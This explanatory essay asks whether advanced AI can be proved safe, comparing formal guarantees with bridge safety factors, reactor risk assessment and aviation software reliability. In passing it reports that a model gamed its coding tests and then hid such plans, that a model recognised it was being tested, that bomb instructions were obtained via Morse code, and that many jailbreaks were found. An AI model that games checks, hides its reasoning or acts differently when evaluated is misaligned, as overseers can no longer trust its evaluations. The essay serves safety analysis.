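# Can advanced AI be proved safe? Mathematical guarantees compared with engineering margins, cryptography and nuclear deterrence

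## What it means to guarantee safety, and what it means to have a margin

Safety researchers disagree about whether anyone can prove that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is safe. Some want a mathematical guarantee before a developer builds or releases a highly capable system. Others expect AI to become safe as bridges and airliners did, through testing, repair and spare capacity, with no proof that an accident cannot happen. A third group thinks neither approach can work for systems more capable than people. The answer affects what regulators can reasonably demand of developers and whether some systems should exist at all.

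The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro hold that proof is the only way to build highly capable AI that people can control. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), which David Dalrymple wrote for the British research agency ARIA, suggests that combining scientific models of the world with proofs may be the way to make AI safe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants developers to show that the calculated risk is below a set limit, as nuclear plant operators must. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects AI to become safe the way jet engines did, through repeated engineering improvement. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can prove an advanced AI safe in general or control it indefinitely.

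### Systems without a blueprint

The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They differ from earlier engineered systems in a way that makes their safety hard to prove.

An engineer designing a bridge starts from a specification, a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do, and chooses each beam to meet it. A programmer writing control software for a lift also starts from a specification, and can afterwards point to the line of code that stops the motor. A frontier model is built differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers set up a network of simple processing units in layers and feed it billions or trillions of examples. When the network makes a mistake, a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the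 connections between units, called weights, to improve its performance. The finished model consists of billions or trillions of these weights. No engineer picked any of them to meet a requirement, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output.

Developers set the algorithm a target that only approximates what they want. For example, a language model may learn to predict the next word of a text, while its developers want it to give accurate and helpful answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that these two aims only partially align. Later rounds of training bring the model closer to what its developers want, but the improvements may not carry over to every input.

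Alignment aims to close that gap by getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations nobody tested. The untested situations are the hard part. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) mentions a model that reliably gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. It also notes that many definitions of alignment cover a system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. But scientists largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's frontier models have, so in practice alignment research deals with behaviour.

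### Three ways to be assured about a lift

A passenger lift illustrates the different kinds of assurance. Its control software runs the motor only when the doors are shut, so an engineer can prove from the software's rules that the lift never moves with its doors open. This is assurance by theorem, which allows no exceptions as long as its assumptions hold.

By contrast, nobody can prove that the rope is unbreakable. Suppose it breaks at ten tonnes and a full car weighs one tonne. The safety margin is the difference, nine tonnes. Engineers often express the margin as a safety factor, which is strength divided by expected load. Here it is ten. A margin covers some problems the designer didn't list, such as a little rust, a crowd or a sudden jolt, but only until they use up the spare strength. Working out the margin requires knowing both the strength and the load.

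A notice beside the alarm button threatens a fine for misuse. This is deterrence, which depends on other people's choices. When the notice works, it is because passengers expect to lose more than they would gain by pressing the button. It does not make misuse impossible or make anything stronger, and a passenger who is drunk, or who does not expect to be caught, may press the button anyway.

### The general form of a guarantee

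A safety guarantee, in the strict sense, is a statement about a system's behaviour that someone has proved from a mathematical model and a list of assumptions. Its general form is short:

*In every state that model M allows, specification S holds.*

M describes the system and the relevant parts of its surroundings. AI researchers use the term "world model" for the part of M that describes the surroundings and can be used to compute the effects of an action. For the lift, M can consist of two facts (whether the doors are open and whether the motor is running) and three rules: the lift starts with its doors shut and its motor off, the motor may start only while the doors are shut, and the doors may open only while the motor is off. S is the requirement that the doors are never open while the motor runs.

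The proof begins with the starting state, which satisfies S. The next step is to show that no single move from a state satisfying S can break S. If the motor starts, the doors were shut, so S still holds. If the doors open, the motor was off, so S still holds. Shutting the doors or stopping the motor cannot break S either. So no sequence of moves, however long, ends with open doors and a running motor. Riding the lift for a year would test only one of these sequences.

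Where chance plays a part, the guarantee takes a number:

*P*<sub>M</sub>(harm) ≤ ε

In words, the probability of harm, computed in the model M, is at most ε, a small figure such as one in a million per year. The subscript M is easy to overlook, but it means that ε does not include the chance that the model describes the world poorly.

People can still die in this lift even if the theorem about it is true. The model may be wrong. In M, a lift with its motor off is at rest, but a loaded car with a worn brake can slide while its doors are open. The specification may also be wrong. S allows the doors to open on an empty shaft, and a lift that never moves satisfies S. Or the machine in use may differ from the one the engineer proved safe, because a mechanic has bridged the door switch with wire to trace a fault and forgotten to remove it. Checking the proof again would not reveal any of these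 problems, because none of them is an error in logic.

All three gaps are wider for AI. Song and colleagues describe a system that found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, produced the words "let's hack", and delivered solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. It met its developers' written specification. When they trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them.

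The gap between the model that was proved safe and the model in use is especially clear when anyone can download and alter the weights, because a theorem about the released weights would not apply to the altered copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the same statement, reports that the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model and keeping it out withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining.

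The gap in the model may be the hardest to close. Two facts were enough to describe the lift, but for a system that talks with millions of people and runs software on their behalf, M would have to describe much about those people and that software. Dalrymple accepts this requirement. In the full text of ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, he lists among the beliefs behind the work that it will eventually be possible to build models, open to human inspection, that comprehensively capture the physical and social conditions of human flourishing. Much of the case for proving general safety depends on this belief.

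Margins are also difficult to apply to AI, because both the load and the strength are hard to measure. Unlike the load on a rope, which is a weight, the load on a chatbot is whatever people type, and some of those people are adversaries searching for an input that will make it fail. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite a competition that found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. They add that developers have greatly increased the effort an attacker needs. That effort is perhaps the closest thing AI has to a measured margin.

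Engineers can measure a rope's strength by loading it until it breaks, and they can trust the result. Tests of an AI model are harder to trust because the model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. When the evaluation group Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded the results could not be reliable evidence of alignment.

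### How proof entered the argument about AI

People hoped to prove an AI safe before frontier models existed, and much of the early discussion took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was concerned with an AI that repeatedly rewrites its own code. Proof was attractive because even a small risk in each rewrite accumulates. If each rewrite had an independent one in 10,000 chance of corrupting the system's aims, the chance that 10,000 rewrites all went well would be 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%.

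Yudkowsky argued in a September 2005 mailing-list message that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, with "no independent sources of failure". He did not claim certainty, because the axioms might be inconsistent. An AI that proved each rewrite correct before adopting it would not add a small independent risk of failure with each one. But if it started from a wrong specification, it would preserve the mistake through every rewrite.

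Some readers thought MIRI was promising a "provably Friendly" AI, "Friendly" being its term for an AI that is good for humanity. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, replied in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) that no system can be provably safe in the strongest sense. Nobody can be completely certain that the formal specification captures everything people care about, or that the proof contains no error. As an example of a faulty proof, he cited a digital signature scheme that cryptographers published in 2007 with a four-page proof of its security. Two years later others showed that the scheme was easy to break, and the proof turned out to contain a mistake.

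The essayist Gwern argues in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that because proofs sometimes turn out to be wrong, there is an upper limit on the confidence any proof can give. Formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of the proof that a system meets its specification, makes these errors much rarer. But it does not address Muehlhauser's worry about the specification itself. He thought this problem was worse for Friendliness than for security or ordinary safety, because specifying Friendliness requires a great deal of philosophy.

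Muehlhauser still wanted proofs because, he wrote, they offer more precision than any other method and complement testing. He did not expect to need a proof of the whole system, and thought one might cover only the top layer of control. His view was close to Omohundro's. Self-Aware Systems' *we can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), which appeared on Omohundro's site in February of that year, described proof as the best current technique for guaranteeing safety. But Muehlhauser's slogan was stronger than his argument. He wrote that an AI its makers have proved correct might work, and that without a proof "it definitely won't work". He showed why a proof is not sufficient, but gave no reason there for thinking it necessary.

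An early critic argued in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* that the Singularity Institute should develop "theoretical perfection and stopgap safety measures" in parallel. The critic thought that Yudkowsky had been too quick to dismiss safety for AI built from methods that merely work in practice, and that people who feel 99% sure of such a judgement are right closer to 70% of the time.

The way AI developed made the critic's concern more pressing. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, one participant guessed that the fastest route to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". The participant added that this would be very different from what someone would build with safety in mind from the beginning. Frontier models are indeed products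 of machine learning. Yudkowsky had imagined proofs about a design that its makers understood, but researchers mostly do not understand how these networks work, and now have to ask what anyone can prove about them.

### What the Singapore Consensus found

The most direct collective answer came from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, held in Singapore on 26 April 2025. In the resulting statement, Song and colleagues separate two questions that people often confuse when they call a system "safe". Validation means checking whether the developers built the right system, so it covers the gap in the specification. Verification means checking whether the system meets the specification they wrote. Formal verification is the special case that gives a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and the difficulties in the lift example all lie in those assumptions.

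According to the consensus statement, techniques that quantify risk could one day give assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but with current models and methods nobody can use them to give strong assurances about how a frontier system will behave. The statement is informed opinion and doesn't prove this, but it deserves some weight because the people who most want such guarantees helped to produce a text that concedes they are not yet available. Tegmark and Russell sat on the planning committee, and Dalrymple was among the contributors.

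The second edition followed a meeting of 18–19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues repeat the finding almost word for word and add that such methods are not common or practical for frontier AI. The tone is a little less enthusiastic than in 2025, when "guaranteed safety by design" had its own subsection. In 2026 the topic shares a subsection with verification. That passage refers to systems that are "in some ways" safe by design and no longer includes the line about a 100% guarantee. Bengio, Clare and colleagues had reached much the same judgement in February 2026. They wrote that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical thresholds of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

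Both editions of the Consensus name narrower targets for formal verification: the code an AI system writes, the software that developers build around a model, and the barriers that are supposed to contain the model.

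## Bridges: how a safety factor works and what it does not cover

Bridge engineers rely on a safety factor, usually set by a design code, and do not try to prove that a bridge cannot fall. People who expect ordinary engineering to make AI safe have practices like this in mind. Bridges are a good test of the idea because engineers have recorded both the method and its failures in detail.

### From one factor to several

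Builders left spare strength in their structures long before anyone could calculate it. In the nineteenth century, railway companies began to run heavy trains over iron girders. Cast iron can snap without warning, so engineers estimated the greatest load a girder would carry and chose one that would break only at several times that load. The Scottish engineer William Rankine was calling this multiple a "factor of safety" by 1858. Engineers set its size from experience. For example, they wanted a larger factor for moving loads than for steady ones.

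A single safety factor has to cover every uncertainty, and some are larger than others. An engineer knows the weight of a concrete deck to within a few percent but can only estimate the heaviest traffic of the next fifty years. In 1926 the German engineer Max Mayer published *Die Sicherheit der Bauwerke* (The Safety of Structures), an early work of what became limit-state design, in which the engineer identifies each condition in which a structure would fail and checks that the structure stays short of it. Code writers later split the single factor into partial factors for loads and for strengths.

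*Reliability Requirements*, a text on how codes set these factors, gives the format in two short formulas:

*R*<sub>d</sub> = *R*<sub>k</sub> / γ<sub>M</sub> and *E*<sub>d</sub> = γ<sub>E</sub> × *E*<sub>k</sub>

The engineer divides a cautious estimate of the bridge's strength, *R*<sub>k</sub>, by a factor γ<sub>M</sub>, and multiplies a cautious estimate of the load's effect, *E*<sub>k</sub>, by a factor γ<sub>E</sub>. The design passes if the reduced strength, *R*<sub>d</sub>, is at least as large as the increased load effect, *E*<sub>d</sub>.

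The Eurocodes, Europe's common design standards, recommend multiplying permanent loads on buildings, such as the building's own weight, by 1.35 and variable loads, such as people and goods, by 1.5. The estimated strength of concrete is usually divided by 1.5, so a column with an estimated strength of 220 tonnes is treated as if it could carry only 147. If the column stands in a monument and carries 90 tonnes of masonry and 10 tonnes of visitors, the increased load is 1.35 × 90 + 1.5 × 10, or 136.5 tonnes, and the design passes. If the same column stands in a warehouse and carries 10 tonnes of building and 90 tonnes of goods, the increased load is 148.5 tonnes, and the design fails. The old single factor, strength divided by total load, would be 2.2 in both cases and would not distinguish them.

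### The reliability index

To decide how large the partial factors should be, code writers need a measure of safety that takes account of scatter. They use the reliability index, written β. Let *R* be the strength of a structure and *E* the load, both of them uncertain. The structure fails if *R* − *E* falls below zero. The index is the mean of that difference divided by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean:

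β = mean(*R* − *E*) / standard deviation(*R* − *E*)

β is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. If load and strength are independent and normally distributed (a bell curve), β also determines the probability of failure.

Suppose the load on a beam has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, while the beam's strength has a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 18. The difference between strength and load has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of the square root of 15² + 18², about 23.4. Dividing 80 by 23.4 gives a β of 3.4, which on a bell curve corresponds to a failure probability of about 3 in 10,000.

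If the load grows by 30 percent, in both mean and standard deviation, to 130 and 19.5, the mean difference shrinks to 50, its standard deviation rises to 26.5, and β falls to 1.9. The probability of failure rises to about 3 in 100. The beam is as strong as before, and its average strength still exceeds the average load by more than a third, but it is now roughly a hundred times more likely to fail.

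Two structures with the same safety factor can differ greatly in how safe they are, because scatter matters as much as the averages do. With the original means of 100 and 180 and standard deviations of 25 and 30, the ratio of average strength to average load is still 1.8, but β is only 2.0 and the probability of failure is about 2 in 100.

*Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how the partial factors relate to this kind of probability. EN 1990, which sets out the basis of design for all the Eurocodes, has a target β of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary structures such as homes and offices. That corresponds to a nominal failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. The minimum β is 4.3 for buildings such as concert halls, where a collapse could kill many people, and 3.3 for farm buildings that people rarely enter.

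These targets are partly an economic choice. *Target Reliability*, guidance from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), treats the target as something to optimize, because more material in the right places costs more but lowers the expected loss. According to the committee, this works mainly when economic losses outweigh deaths, injuries and cultural losses.

Under EN 1990, these failure probabilities are notional values for setting safety factors and comparing designs. They may not match how often structures actually fail, partly because they leave out human error.

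### Quebec and Tacoma Narrows

The Quebec Bridge was going to have the longest span in the world. On 29 August 1907, during construction, its southern half fell into the St Lawrence River and killed 75 workers. The designers had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly recalculating the weight, so the bridge was considerably heavier than they had calculated. When the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, learned of the difference, much of the steel was already made, and he judged that the safety margin would cover the extra weight. But he had also allowed unusually high stresses, and the members in compression buckled because the lattice bars holding them together were too weak.

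Calculating β would not have saved the bridge, because an engineer who enters the wrong weight gets a reassuring answer. When the European codes arrived, the engineers Thorburn and MacArthur thought that too much emphasis on partial factors disguised the greatest danger to the public, gross error in design or construction. For example, if one design in 1,000 contains a serious mistake and one in ten of those structures falls, mistakes alone bring down one structure in 10,000, which is more than the whole nominal probability of failure behind a β of 3.8. The Eurocodes deal with mistakes through supervision and inspection, outside the formulas. For structures whose failure would have the worst consequences, EN 1990 recommends that a separate organization check the design.

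The design of the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, had no comparable arithmetic error. The bridge opened in July 1940 and fell on 7 November that year in a wind of about 42 miles an hour, although it was strong enough for its traffic and for the steady push of a much stronger wind. The deck was so narrow and shallow that it twisted easily. As it twisted, the wind pushed it further in the direction it was already moving, so every swing took energy from the wind and the next one was larger. Eventually the hangers broke and the deck dropped into the water.

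The designers had treated wind as a load to compare with the bridge's strength. Their calculations left out this self-feeding motion, now known as flutter. Stronger cables would have raised the calculated safety factor but done little to stop the twisting. That required a stiffer deck or one that let air through. Engineers now test models of long bridges in wind tunnels for this reason.

### Baltimore: a load that outgrew the bridge

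Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge opened in 1977. At about 1:29 in the morning on 26 March 2024, the *Dali*, a container ship 984 feet long, lost power while leaving the harbour and struck one of the two piers that held up the main span. The span collapsed, and six road workers died. *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, traces the first blackout to one loose signal wire, which a misplaced label sleeve had kept from fitting fully into its socket.

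The bridge's designers worked from a 1969 code that did not mention ship collisions. They nevertheless gave the main piers fenders of crushable concrete and timber and placed four round barriers in the water nearby, according to the NTSB's interim report, *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025). Within about three years of the opening, a ship with roughly a tenth of the *Dali*'s displacement lost its steering and hit the same pier as the *Dali*. The fender stopped it, and the pier suffered only minor damage. Workers then rebuilt the fender to the original design.

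The largest container ships were about 700 feet long when the bridge opened, and some now exceed 1,300 feet. The *Dali* displaced more than 112,000 tonnes. According to the NTSB, it hit the pier with over four times the sideways force the pier could withstand, so the safety factor for that load was less than a quarter. Inspectors had found the bridge in satisfactory condition in May 2023 and rated its pier protection as working properly. They were checking for damage and decay, so a bridge could pass even if ships had become too large for its piers to withstand a collision.

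A method for calculating the danger already existed. After a ship brought down part of Florida's Sunshine Skyway Bridge in 1980, the NTSB asked for standards, and in 1991 the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) published a formula for the yearly frequency of collapse:

*AF* = *N* × *PA* × *PG* × *PC* × *PF*

*N* is the number of ships a year that could strike a given part of the bridge. *PA* is the probability that a ship goes off course, *PG* the probability that an off-course ship hits that part, and *PC* the probability that the impact brings the bridge down. *PF* adjusts for anything that shields the pier. The engineer repeats the calculation for each pier and class of ship and adds the results.

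After the collapse, NTSB investigators applied this formula to the Key Bridge and its recent traffic. They calculated a collapse frequency of 0.002921 a year, or about one collapse in 340 years. That is just over 29 times AASHTO's threshold of 0.0001 a year for bridges of this importance. The two piers beside the shipping channel accounted for nearly all of the risk.

The bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had never made the calculation. AASHTO recommended it for older bridges, but nobody could require it. At a meeting of the port's safety committee in March 2006, a representative of the authority acknowledged that the bridge was not designed to withstand being hit by a large vessel. Committee members raised the subject for years afterwards, but NTSB investigators found that the discussions led to no action.

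The investigators identified 68 other bridges whose owners had not assessed them against recent traffic. By November 2025, 13 owners had finished the calculation, and five of those owners had at least one bridge above the threshold. Both spans of Maryland's Bay Bridge were above it.

The NTSB points out that being below the threshold would not make a bridge safe in any absolute sense. A bridge with a constant risk of 0.0001 a year would have about a 0.5 percent chance of being brought down by a ship over fifty years, some 70 times the nominal probability behind the European target of 3.8. The two figures cover different dangers, but the size of the gap suggests how much acceptable risk depends on who sets it and for what purpose.

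### Can a margin cover the unknown?

In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (2011), Doorn and the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argue that engineers would lose something by replacing safety factors with calculated probabilities, because the factors are indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

Engineers have traditionally relied on the safety factor to cover heavier loads and weaker materials than they expected, faults in the theory of how structures fail, undiscovered ways of failing, and human mistakes. They have data on loads and materials, but any probability they assign to the other dangers is mostly a guess. A designer who calculates the failure probability from the data alone, then trims the structure until it only just meets the target, may remove strength that also protected against those other dangers, and the calculation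 would not show the loss.

The first argument for using probabilities is that a fixed safety factor protects structures unevenly. In the worked example, the same ratio of 1.8 corresponded to a failure probability of 3 in 10,000 or 2 in 100, depending on the scatter. An engineer who looks only at the ratio will waste material on some structures and leave others weak. Probabilities also help in deciding where to spend money, and Doorn and Hansson themselves consider them particularly useful for setting priorities and judging what a safety measure achieves. At the Key Bridge, for example, a larger factor on the weight of traffic would have done little for a pier hit from the side, but with the ship-collision formula the owner would have known which piers to protect.

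A more ambitious reply to Hansson is that probability can express ignorance as well as observed frequency. On this Bayesian view, an engineer who doubts a theory can assign a probability to its being wrong and include it in the total. Vrouwenvelder, in *Reliability based structural design*, accepts that this approach should in principle handle every uncertainty, but reports that engineers still use other safety concepts alongside it, such as robustness, which means designing a structure so that local damage does not spread. This is some evidence for Hansson, because engineers would have less need for these other concepts if they could put trustworthy numbers on everything they did not know.

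The Tacoma Narrows collapse is evidence against the stronger claim that a margin protects against unknown dangers in general. A margin helps only if the extra strength can resist the particular danger. Extra strength in a beam, like that in the lift's rope, will help with a crowd or some rust, but not necessarily with flutter or a ship collision. Doorn and Hansson conclude that engineers should treat probabilities and margins as complementary, and the three collapses support this. A probability covers only the dangers included in the model, while a margin can also cover dangers that nobody modelled, provided they act on a part that someone has strengthened.

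Most of the safety factors proposed in the Eurocodes come mainly from long building experience, with statistics in a supporting role. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* notes that because most structures never collapse, engineers generally do not know how much strength they have in reserve. A century of standing bridges is therefore good evidence that the factors are large enough, but weak evidence about how much larger the loads could become before the bridges failed.

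### What would count as load and strength for an AI system?

The closest match to a bridge's strength is the effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards, and the closest match to its load is the effort an attacker puts in. Both can be measured in the same unit, such as hours of skilled work, so one can be divided by the other. If an expert needs 40 hours to defeat a safeguard and the typical attacker gives up after four, the safety factor is ten.

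Developers can measure that strength, at least roughly, by paying experts to attack the model and timing them. But the result can become outdated overnight. Once one attacker publishes a working method, the next may need only minutes, and every copy of the model becomes weaker at once. The load is harder to estimate. The worked example treated load and strength as independent, but attackers, unlike the wind, look for the weakest place. If the heaviest loads tend to meet the weakest points, giving a correlation of −0.5 between load and strength, β in that example drops from 3.4 to 2.8 and failure becomes about eight times more likely.

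AI companies also use another kind of margin. They set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and add a buffer below them. In this case, the load is the harm a model could help cause, and the strength is how much of that harm the company's protections and the rest of society could absorb. Testers can estimate part of the load by giving the model difficult tasks, but nobody has a comparable test for what society could absorb.

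For alignment, the load might be how much a situation differs from anything in training, together with how much the model could gain by misbehaving. The strength would be the greatest load under which the model still does what its developers intend. No one has a unit for either quantity. A rope that holds nine tonnes will hold eight, so one heavy test covers all the lighter loads. Even with units, we could not assume the same of AI models, because passing a hard test does not establish that a model will pass an easier one. The model that explained bomb-making in Morse code had presumably refused many plainer and more insistent requests. A test of a model's strength therefore covers little beyond the cases it contained.

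Ordinary use is easier to measure. A developer can count how many tasks a model performs and sample them for errors, much as AASHTO's formula starts from a count of ships. With enough samples, this gives a fair estimate of how often common failures occur, but it is little help with rare ones. The estimate also holds only while the model's work stays the same. If a company tests a model as a chatbot and later gives it access to email, bank accounts and the company's own computers, a mistake can do much more damage. The model's weights have not changed, just as the Key Bridge's piers had not. AASHTO's recommendation to reassess old bridges whenever their traffic changes would apply here too.

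AI developers cannot borrow the experience behind bridge engineers' safety factors. Engineers could set those factors by tradition because steel and concrete behave much as they did a century ago, and because they learned something from each collapse that applied to the next bridge. Developers replace frontier models within months, and it is unclear how much one model's safety record applies to its successor.

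## Reactors, airliners and the first atomic bomb: what supports a claim of one in a million

Bridge engineers don't have to take their failure probabilities literally because they also have a century of experience with standing bridges. The people who licensed the first large nuclear reactors had no such record, and nobody wanted to wait for accidents in order to measure how often they happen. They instead calculated the accident rate using probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident that has never happened into smaller failures that happen fairly often.

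### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s to study how a nuclear missile might launch by accident. Suppose a reactor has two diesel generators to run its cooling pumps when the electricity grid fails. The top of the tree is "no power from the generators", which happens if both generators fail to start or if the fuel tank they share is empty. The engineer multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen to cause the failure, and adds the probabilities when any one event is enough. Adding is accurate as long as the probabilities are small. If each generator fails to start 3 times in 100, both fail 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 of the time. If the tank is empty 1 time in 10,000, the total is 0.0009 + 0.0001, or 1 in 1,000.

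An event tree runs forwards from a mishap, such as the loss of grid power, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in ten years, the generators then fail 1 time in 1,000, and the crew then fails 1 time in 5 to restore power before the core overheats. This sequence melts the core 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.00002 times a year, or once in 50,000 years. A full assessment adds up the frequencies of thousands of such sequences.

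None of the input probabilities is very small, and an engineer could check each against maintenance records. The result is tiny because they are multiplied together, which is correct only if the failures are independent or each probability accounts for the failures before it. Suppose a flood that comes once in 1,000 years cuts the grid connection and disables both generators. Even if the crew restores power in time after four floods out of five, floods alone would melt the core once in 5,000 years, ten times as often as the whole sequence above. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. Adding a third generator in the same basement would greatly reduce the calculated risk without reducing the risk from the flood.

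### The Reactor Safety Study and what happened afterwards

A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology completed the first full assessment of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. The team analysed two American plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. According to the study's summary, the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people was about one in a million per year, roughly the same as the chance that a meteorite would kill that many.

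The commission then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the group endorsed the method, but it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the error bounds were "greatly understated". The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The accident was consistent with the finding by Rasmussen's team that small leaks and human error contributed much of the risk. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe.

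Power reactors around the world have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at the predicted rate we would expect one severe accident. There have been three: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If accidents arrive independently at an average of one per period, three or more will turn up about 8 percent of the time, which is unlucky but no refutation. But Fukushima destroyed three cores, and five or more melted cores would turn up less than half a percent of the time. Whether the record contradicts the prediction depends largely on whether Fukushima counts once or three times. (The comparison is rough in any case, because the study covered two American designs and Chernobyl's reactor was a very different Soviet one.)

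At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid on 11 March 2011, and the diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high came over defences that the owner, TEPCO, had planned for a wave of 5.7 metres. Many of the generators and much of the switchgear were in basements. The water disabled all but one of the working generators, as well as the batteries at two of the three reactors that had been running. The plant had many separate sources of power, but one wave disabled nearly all of them. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of 15.7 metres was possible, but the company asked for further study instead of building defences against it.

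Even so, the reactor analysts' estimate was within a factor of about five of the observed rate. The managers of the American space shuttle did far worse. The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), recalls that they told the inquiry into the 1986 *Challenger* disaster that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, two of its 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, had killed their crews.

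### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators are much stricter, asking that each type of failure that would destroy an airliner occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this figure on past accident rates. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused around a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed all the systems together one serious accident per 10 million hours. They roughly assumed that an airliner has a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, which left one per billion hours for each.

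Engineers can build a fault tree for pumps, wires and hydraulic lines from measured failure rates. They have no such rates to multiply for software, because it fails from mistakes in the code rather than wear, and every copy contains the same mistakes. The obvious alternative is to run the software for a long time and see whether it fails.

How long is long enough? Suppose a system has a constant chance *p* of failing in each trial. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After a clean record we cannot conclude that *p* is zero, but we can reject any *p* so large that a clean record would have been a surprise. With the usual 95 percent standard, the largest *p* we cannot reject is the one for which a clean record had a 5 percent chance:

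(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in 1983 that if 3,000 patients take a new drug and none dies of it, the drug may still kill as many as 1 in 1,000.

To show by testing that software fails at most once in a billion hours, an engineer needs about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand. Price puts the world's commercial traffic at about 100,000 flights a day. If the average flight lasts two hours, every airliner in the world would have to fly the same unchanged software for about 41 years without a failure to accumulate those hours.

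Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published this result for flight-control software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined proposed ways around it, such as having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two versions would hardly ever fail together. But Butler and Finelli found that showing the failures were independent would take as long as testing the whole system. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already reported an experiment in 1986 that gave reason to doubt independence. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent, because the programmers had found the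 same parts of the problem hard.

In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If you start with no opinion about the failure rate and watch the software run for *t* hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t* / (*t* + *s*). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is one in two, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million. Any greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the care taken in development, the record of similar products or a proof. Littlewood and Strigini thought that all of these helped but that none came near to justifying a claim of one in a billion.

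Regulators have in effect accepted this. DO-178B, the airborne software standard the industry adopted in 1992, bases the amount of checking a program needs on how bad its failure would be, and it states that passing the checks does not establish a failure rate for the software. So the target of one in a billion is partly a calculation about hardware and partly a convention about how carefully people must work. The convention has worked very well, though it does not catch everything. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a control program repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was faulty. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds.

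The rule of three applies to AI models too. If a model passes 30,000 randomly chosen tests, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. A service that answers a million requests a day could still fail 100 times a day at that rate. The rule also assumes that testers recognize failures and that the tests resemble real use. The second assumption is false under distribution shift, when real use differs systematically from the tests.

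### Would a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

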